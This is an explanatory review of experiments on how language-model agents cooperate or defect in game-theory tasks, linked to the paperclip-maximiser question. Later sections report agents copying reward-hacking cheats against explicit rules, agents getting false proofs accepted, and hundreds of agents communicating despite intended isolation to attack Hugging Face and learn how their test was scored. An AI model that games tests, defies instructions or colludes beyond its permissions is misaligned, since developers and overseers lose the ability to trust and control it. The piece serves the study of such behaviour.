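The promise-breaking result is both discouraging and useful for anyone hoping to make agreements with AIs. The late checkpoint could not be relied on to keep its promise when it expected a reward for breaking it, but it did so in 91% of runs when it expected a reward for honesty. An agent like that might keep an agreement as long as someone it cannot fool controls the reward.

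## How AI agents behave in experiments on cooperation

Researchers have had language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games many thousands of times, against each other, simple programs and people. Some models almost never cooperate and others almost always do, and changing the rules can move the same model from one extreme to the other.

### Ten rounds with GPT-4

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The models played each other in 1,224 games of ten rounds, drawn from six families of two-player games. The researchers called the two choices J and F so that words like "cooperate" wouldn't influence the models' answers. In their main Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 10 and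 the other got nothing.

GPT-4 scored better than the other models, mainly because it defected readily. It never cooperated again after a program defected in the first round, even though the program cooperated in the other nine. Akata and colleagues changed the order of the options, the labels, the cover story and the currency, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in almost every version. When they told it in advance that the program would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. It began to forgive only when they pointed out that the other player might make mistakes.

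A paperclip maximiser would have been as unforgiving as GPT-4. If an opponent will cooperate whatever happens, defecting earns 10 points a round instead of 8, so a player that forgave would lose 18 points over nine rounds. But GPT-4 doesn't seem to have worked this out as a maximiser would. It played the same way whatever the chance of another round, and it did badly in a game where the players do best by taking turns. From the fifth round it correctly predicted that its partner was alternating, but it kept choosing its own favourite option, which lost it points. It began to take turns only when the researchers had it think through its partner's next move before choosing.

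### How much the future counts

In theory, players should cooperate less when they are less likely to meet again. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested this in seven tournaments. Most began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as Tit for Tat, and of two language models. Every player played every other, and strategies that scored above average tended to gain copies in the next phase, while weak ones died out. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after each round, and the researchers told the models what it was.

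Players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got nothing. As in the repeated game with the maximiser, defecting against an opponent that never cooperates again after a defection scores more than cooperating only if the chance of another round is below 50%. Defecting is therefore the better choice when the game has a 75% chance of stopping after each round, but not when the chance is 10% or 25%.

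| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini followed the strategy favoured by the expected payoffs, and by the last phase of the 75% tournament it held 16 of the 24 places. GPT-4o mini cooperated more as cooperation became less advantageous, and it died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between cooperation rates of 2% and 96% is too large to be due to chance.

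A known final round is a harder test of cooperation, because nobody can punish a defection in it. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, studied 25 models in 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. In the cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, where people usually cooperate between 10% and 20% of the time.

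Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, while Gemini uses it to build a reputation. If so, cooperation is a terminal goal for Claude and an instrumental goal for Gemini. He admits that Claude may just not be inclined to apply last-round reasoning to cooperation. Gemini's pattern is easier to interpret, and it is what one would expect from a paperclip maximiser that needed its partner for nine rounds and no longer needed it after that. Anyone who watched only those nine rounds would have thought Gemini a fairly reliable partner.

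### Models that reason before they choose

Models that work through a problem before answering have often cooperated less than models that don't. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four pairs of models in single-round games, running each game 100 times. The table shows how often each model cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Developer | Model without explicit reasoning | Reasoning model |
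|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95 | o1: 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96 | Flash Thinking: 3 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100 | With extended thinking: 96 |

Li and Shirado tested GPT-4o with and without step-by-step reasoning in a *public goods game*, in which four players choose whether to pay into a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally. A player gets back only half of what they pay in, but all four do better if everyone pays. GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time when it answered at once and 33% of the time after 15 steps of reasoning. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar gap in public goods games where players could join a scheme for punishing free-riders.

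These results count against the idea that better reasoning makes an agent kinder, but they don't show that the reasoning models played well. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by taking advantage of them, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. Hofstadter's argument should work best for players like four copies of the same model, since they are very likely to choose alike. However, they would have had no reason to use it if they didn't know they were playing copies of themselves.

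Reasoning only partly explains the results, since Claude cooperated with or without it and DeepSeek's V3 hardly cooperated at all. In Affonso's larger study, a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and changed greatly between generations. OpenAI's small models fell from 50% with GPT-4o mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57%.

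Part of the spread may come from the opponents. The most capable models in the study played only against fixed strategies, some of which always defect, whereas the smaller ones also played each other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5% of the time after a defection, so its average depended heavily on its opponents. GPT-5 Nano's average did not, because it cooperated only 2% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated. Newer models have replaced all of these and may behave differently, given how much the results varied.

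### Playing with people

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play for money in university laboratories. Most played GPT-5.2 and knew their partner was an AI. Each person played seven games, and after every round there was an 80% chance of another round. Without chatting, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single chat with the AI before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only slightly further.

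People who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, although the difference was no longer clear by the last three games. Those paired with the AI also had longer to talk, 120 seconds rather than 40. GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating. When cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first, and the AI then retaliated for longer than people did.

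Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of the people who chatted with the AI before every round cooperated with it unconditionally, compared with 15% of those who had a human partner. They caution that cooperation broke down in so few games that it is hard to tell unconditional from conditional cooperation. If the estimate is roughly right, it is a little worrying. GPT-5.2 didn't exploit unconditional cooperators, but PrudentBot, the program that defects against them, would have, and so would a paperclip maximiser.

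In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56% of rounds when they kept the same partner and in 29% when partners changed, but most of the models hardly reacted to the difference. Gemma dropped only from 93% to 88%. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, so it was not cooperating out of concern for its future score. Phi changed in the opposite direction from people, from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with changing ones.

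### Goals assigned by instruction

None of these models had the goal of making paperclips to begin with, but researchers can instruct a model to pursue a particular goal during a game. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) describes an earlier study that instructed GPT-3 models to be selfish, to care about fairness, or to maximise the players' combined payoff. The most advanced model followed each instruction precisely. With no instruction, it consistently chose the largest combined payoff. Less advanced models could not adjust their behaviour to the instructions.

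An instruction doesn't always turn a model into a maximiser, though. Payne and Alloui-Cros told every model to maximise its total score, but GPT-4o mini still cooperated so much that it went extinct. A model that obeys an instruction to be selfish is also, in one sense, doing what people want. Its ability to play a selfish character doesn't show what it would do if training had given it a selfish goal and its users told it to be nice.

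### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agents that cooperate best with one another may do so at their users' expense. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

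When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced most of the difference to one added sentence, which said that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents who later saw in the shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

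Other models reacted in the same direction, but to different degrees. The table gives the share of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. Vaid notes that in another team's study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere.

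Catching the cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if the system had not yet approved the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted in the record.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the same agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

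Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or because it shows them how to pass a test they couldn't otherwise pass. The evidence partly supports both explanations. Changing only whether a cheat was labelled accepted or rejected made a large difference, but many agents copied rejected cheats too. Neither explanation requires the agents to care about each other or to have agreed on anything.

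The pattern also appears outside faulty programming tests. Google DeepMind told 100 agents working on mathematical proofs not to cheat, but 14% did anyway, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. After one agent found a way to get false proofs accepted, the group "solved" its last 34 problems in under half an hour. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents objected by warning others or filing complaints, but had no way to stop the cheating.

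### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

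Most of these agents had impossible tasks because of an unintended flaw in the test. They wanted a passing score, and they worked together to find ways of getting one that would work for many tasks. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. They recognised that the attack went beyond what they had been asked to do. Their motive resembles the one Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, but here hundreds of agents shared it.

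The agents were well organised. One of them handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and others passed work further down. Some ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the result. Some of these agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they expected to sacrifice little by taking the risk.

The agents were not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that shared a useful trick lost nothing if another agent also passed, so each had a selfish reason to help. The incident shows that large numbers of AI agents can act together against their developer's wishes when their interests happen to coincide, and that alone may be dangerous. It isn't evidence that they can overcome a real conflict of interest among themselves, which is harder.

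It also doesn't show how readily the behaviour spreads to agents that start out honest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent would probably not have found the others unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. METR's figures are estimates. Its investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on site, and they relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to do much of the reading.

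### Familiar games and worthless points

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model that cooperates, retaliates or defects in the last round may be repeating what players in textbooks do. Researchers have tried to prevent this. Akata and colleagues used neutral labels, and Li and Shirado didn't tell their models that the public goods game had several rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that models can't rely much on memorised play when the ending is uncertain and the opponents are unfamiliar. These precautions help, but a model can still recognise the game from the payoffs, and it may also infer that it is being tested.

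The points are a more basic difficulty, because nobody knows whether a language model cares about them at all. It might care more about seeming fair. With the payoffs that GPT-4 faced, a player who expects the other to cooperate does better by cooperating too if it gives the other's points more than a quarter of the weight of its own:

8 + 8*w* > 10, so *w* > 1/4

Here *w* is that weight. Such a player would have no reason to defect against a cooperator. Yudkowsky said much the same of readers who sympathise with the other prisoner in the prison story. GPT-4o's cooperation, 95 times out of 100, may therefore have involved no sacrifice. The same doubt applies to the models that defected, since they may have treated the game as a puzzle with a correct answer.

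The games also gave no player a way to take everything and stop needing the others. A defector could win only a few extra points, and the humans who played with GPT-5.2 kept their money. For a paperclip maximiser, the important moment comes when it has nothing more to gain or fear from people. The last round of a ten-round game is the closest these experiments come to that moment, but it resembles it only weakly.

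The results are therefore useful evidence about the agents that companies now deploy, which negotiate, share work and copy each other. They are only weak evidence about a paperclip maximiser. Even with high cooperation rates, they can't establish whether an agent with an alien goal would betray people once it could do so safely.

### A closer test

Researchers could come closer to a paperclip maximiser by training the goal into a model rather than describing it in a prompt. In a sealed simulation, they might train a small model to make as many copies as possible of a meaningless pattern. They would first check that it had acquired the goal. With nobody else involved, it should prefer a 21% chance of 100 copies to a certain 20, as an agent that valued every copy equally would. It should also refuse to let anyone change its goal to a different pattern, unless the change led to more copies of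 the present one.

Researchers could then place the agent in what looks like ordinary work, such as running a warehouse, where it shares materials with simulated people who need them. An agreement gives the agent enough material for 60 copies. If it tries to seize the people's share, it can make 100 copies if it succeeds and none if it fails. A pure maximiser would keep the agreement while its chance of success was below 60% and break it above that. Researchers could vary the chance without telling the agent, so that it had to judge its own power from events.

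Runs in which the agent was certain to succeed would be the most informative. Researchers could reduce the material the people needed to one unit out of 100, so that the agent would give up little by sparing them. A pure maximiser would still take that unit, but an agent with even the slight concern for people that Christiano thinks training might leave behind would let them keep it. In a comparison run, the same agreement would reserve the unit, but not for anyone. An agent that left the unit alone in both runs would probably be following a habit of keeping agreements, while one that left it only for people would be showing something more like concern.

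This test would have weaknesses. The model might realise that the people were simulated, or its training might have produced only a shallow imitation of the goal. A small model that is powerful inside a simulated warehouse is also far less capable than a superintelligence. But if a model passed every check for the alien goal and still left the last unit for people, that would be evidence that concern learned from human text can persist alongside such a goal. If it took the unit as soon as the risk was gone, that would support Yudkowsky's account of how such an agent behaves, but not his view that ordinary training is likely to produce one.
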